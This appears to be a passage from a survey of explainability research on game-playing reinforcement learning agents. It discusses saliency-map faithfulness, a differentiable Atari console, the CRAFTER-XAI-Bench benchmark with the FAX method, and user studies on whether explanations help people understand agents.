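Saliency methods disagree partly because they explain different outputs of the network. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at marked the on-screen score, but maps from the other methods regularly did. The score is a good indicator of how well the game is going, so it can affect the values of all the actions without changing which action is best. Two maps of the same network can therefore differ even if each is faithful to the output it explains.

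### A console whose workings are known

Attributions would be easier to judge on a system that people already understand completely. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, the MOS 6502. The methods found structure that looked meaningful but did not match how the chip is organised. The Atari 2600 uses a cheaper version of the same chip. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026), Maier, Bayer and Krauss rebuilt the whole console in software so that researchers can compute gradients through it.

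They wrote two versions in different programming languages and compared both with the emulator used in the original deep Q-network research. On all 64 supported games, both versions matched the emulator's 128 bytes of console memory and every pixel on the screen in every frame of the test runs.

Gradients are a problem because a console works with whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions. A tiny change to an input usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Maier and colleagues give such steps both an exact "hard" result and a smooth "soft" one, and combine them:

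$$\text{output} = \text{soft} + \text{sg}(\text{hard} - \text{soft})$$

The operator $\text{sg}$ makes the gradient calculation treat the bracket as a constant. The output equals the hard result, while the gradient comes from the soft one.

The researchers demonstrated the idea on Space Invaders, where the joystick moves a cannon. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero, because the program stores the cannon's position as a whole number. A saliency map based on this gradient would wrongly indicate that the joystick has no effect on the screen. After they smoothed the position, the gradient for pushing right fell entirely on the cannon. Working backwards from the cannon's movement also recovered the controls, with values of 35.7 for right, −35.7 for left, and zero for up and down.

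This shows that researchers can check an attribution against the console's known workings. Whether an existing method would find the right answer unaided remains untested, because Maier and colleagues added the smoothing where they knew the ordinary gradient would vanish. The paper validates the platform but does not rank attribution methods or study a trained agent.

Knowing the game's program also doesn't reveal an agent's policy, which determines how the screen leads to a joystick movement. The program determines how that movement changes the memory and the screen. Someone could know every instruction in Pong and still not know whether a network follows the ball or the opponent's paddle. Testing explanations of a policy requires a policy whose rule is known, such as a simple hand-written program that plays on this console. Maier and colleagues leave the extension to learned agents for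 future work.

### Predicting decisions in Crafter

Another way to test an explanation is to check what it implies the policy will do next. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRAFTER-XAI-Bench for this purpose. The benchmark uses three policies trained with different rewards to play Crafter, an open-world game. Diamond Seeker gets extra reward for achievements related to diamonds, Item Hoarder gets more for a larger inventory, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a situation and a question, such as why the policy makes a pickaxe instead of a sword.

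The explanations are in words. A language model reads each one and writes five predictions, each stating what the policy will do if the situation changes in a particular way. The benchmark makes each change, runs the policy and counts the correct predictions. A language model also gives separate scores for qualities such as fluency.

| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
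| Raw outputs of several explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a general review of its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, with tests of its claims (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The language model without tools had no access to the policy, yet its explanations were as fluent as the others. Giving it tools, including Shapley values, barely improved the predictions. FAX, the method Kim and colleagues propose, splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the policy. For example, FAX can test the claim that the policy made a stone pickaxe to gather iron by removing the iron and checking whether the action changes. FAX deletes or rewrites any claim that fails.

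The improvement came from these tests rather than from rewriting. When Kim and colleagues applied FAX and the general review to identical drafts, FAX scored 0.22 higher (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28) and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. It used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 without the checking stage.

FAX has an advantage on this benchmark because it checks claims by editing situations, which is also how the benchmark scores explanations. The predictions also depend on the explanation, so an explanation that makes a few safe claims gets easier tests. Kim and colleagues compare their score to precision. An explanation could score perfectly while leaving out most of the causes of a decision, so the benchmark does not measure coverage completeness. No people took part, and the same language model produced both the explanations and the predictions.

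Kim and colleagues also found that a prediction test can fail to measure faithfulness. On three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, the language model without tools scored 0.74, slightly above FAX's 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5. Without ever querying the classifiers, it could often predict their outputs from general knowledge, for instance that high glucose is a sign of diabetes. When the researchers removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it, the score without tools fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 according to its text, while FAX scored 0.71. The Crafter policies make a better test because knowing the game does not reveal which policy is playing.

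### What people find convincing

Researchers sometimes compare saliency maps with where people look. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2021 study by Guo and colleagues in which the maps of Atari agents became more like human gaze as the agents learned to play better. The agents may have come to rely on the same things as people. But an agent can play well by using something that people ignore, and a faithful map of that agent should differ from human gaze.

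Iyer and colleagues tested whether people could read their object saliency maps. Participants watched a clip of Ms. Pac-Man, saw three frames of a map, and judged whether the map matched the clip. In half of the 20 trials, the map came from a different clip. People could match maps to scenes, but a picture that outlined every object on the screen would also pass this test without containing any information about the network.

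People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a map they can read. In pilot tests for *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021), some participants thought an agent was good because its map was bright in many places, which suggested to them that it considered more information. But the agent had not yet learned which information was important.

### Whether maps help people

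Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, a control and one that relied on the hint pixels. The students judged which agent had the more robust strategy, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and judged again.

| Judged more robust | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent using the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Could not tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

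Without maps, 67.7% of students thought the flawed agent mainly used the ball. With maps, the same percentage correctly named the hint pixels, so the maps were useful for finding a single visible flaw. But every student saw the plain videos first, so watching the agents a second time may have contributed to the improvement.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran a larger experiment with 124 people who had no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to choose one of four areas to attack at each of 14 decision points. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. The bars split the expected reward for each action into types, such as damage to enemy forts. To make the maps, the researchers changed properties of objects in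 the game, such as their health or whether they were friendly, and measured the effect on each type of expected reward.

Afterwards, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group ($p = 0.005$). Across all four groups, seeing reward bars had a significant effect ($p = 0.012$), but seeing maps had only a marginal one ($p = 0.086$). The bars also revealed a fault in the agent, which expected large penalties for hurting its allies even when it was attacking enemies. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

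Participants also predicted each decision before seeing its explanation, and no group improved during the session. At three decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the control group best. Some participants in the group with both tried to take everything into account, and that group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. But everyone who had only reward bars mispredicted a decision in which the agent's own health was important. An explanation can therefore help people predict some decisions and hinder them on others.

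Anderson and colleagues call their explanations "complete" because the interface showed every input and output of the agent. This meaning differs from both coverage completeness and additive completeness. Their results suggest that showing more can make an explanation harder to use.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues compared the effect of choosing which moments people see with the effect of adding saliency maps to those moments. Their 133 online participants watched short clips of three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. One was an ordinary agent, one earned reward only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Some participants saw randomly chosen moments, while others saw varied moments in which the agent's best action had a much higher value than its second-best. Half of each group also saw saliency maps.

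Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, and chose which of two agents they would want to play for them.

| Moments shown | Saliency maps | Score for picking objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Choosing important moments helped more than adding maps. People who saw those moments also identified the agents' goals, such as eating power pills, more often. The maps produced no significant improvement in either task, and participants were no more satisfied with explanations that included them. With random moments, the maps may have made people worse at picking objects. The researchers tested only for improvement and got a $p$-value of 0.965, so a test in the other direction would have given about 0.035. They made many comparisons,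 however, so this could be a chance result.

Some participants may have ignored the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave for their answers about the agents' strategies mentioned the highlighting. Among participants who saw important moments, those with maps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the strategies ($p = 0.088$), mostly because they noticed that the agents relied on the area around Ms. Pac-Man.

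The maps had a weakness that may have made them less useful. They came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the value of the chosen action back through the network and divides it among the inputs, so that the scores add up to that value. When Huber, Weitz and colleagues randomised the network's weights, they found the maps did not depend enough on the last two layers, which turn visual features into action values. Maps for different actions therefore looked too similar. The study is good evidence that these maps did not help, but more faithful maps might have done better.

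Saliency maps may be more useful to the people who train agents. *Attention Trajectories* examined simulated arms that had to press the button matching a colour on a display. The agents' saliency was higher for readings from the arm's joints and muscles than for the camera image, so the researchers suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. Agents trained with buttons that moved had significantly more saliency on the buttons, which fits this idea. But they also performed much worse, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in what they relied on. Moving the buttons for the original agents would test the idea more directly.

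The agents in all these tests played games or acted in simulators. CRAFTER-XAI-Bench used language models to write explanations, but the policies were game-playing networks. The results may not carry over to language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning. These agents may read the same fact in their instructions, their earlier notes and a tool's output, so redundant causes could be common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes input attribution in its survey of interpretability, but concentrates on methods that study a network's internal computations.
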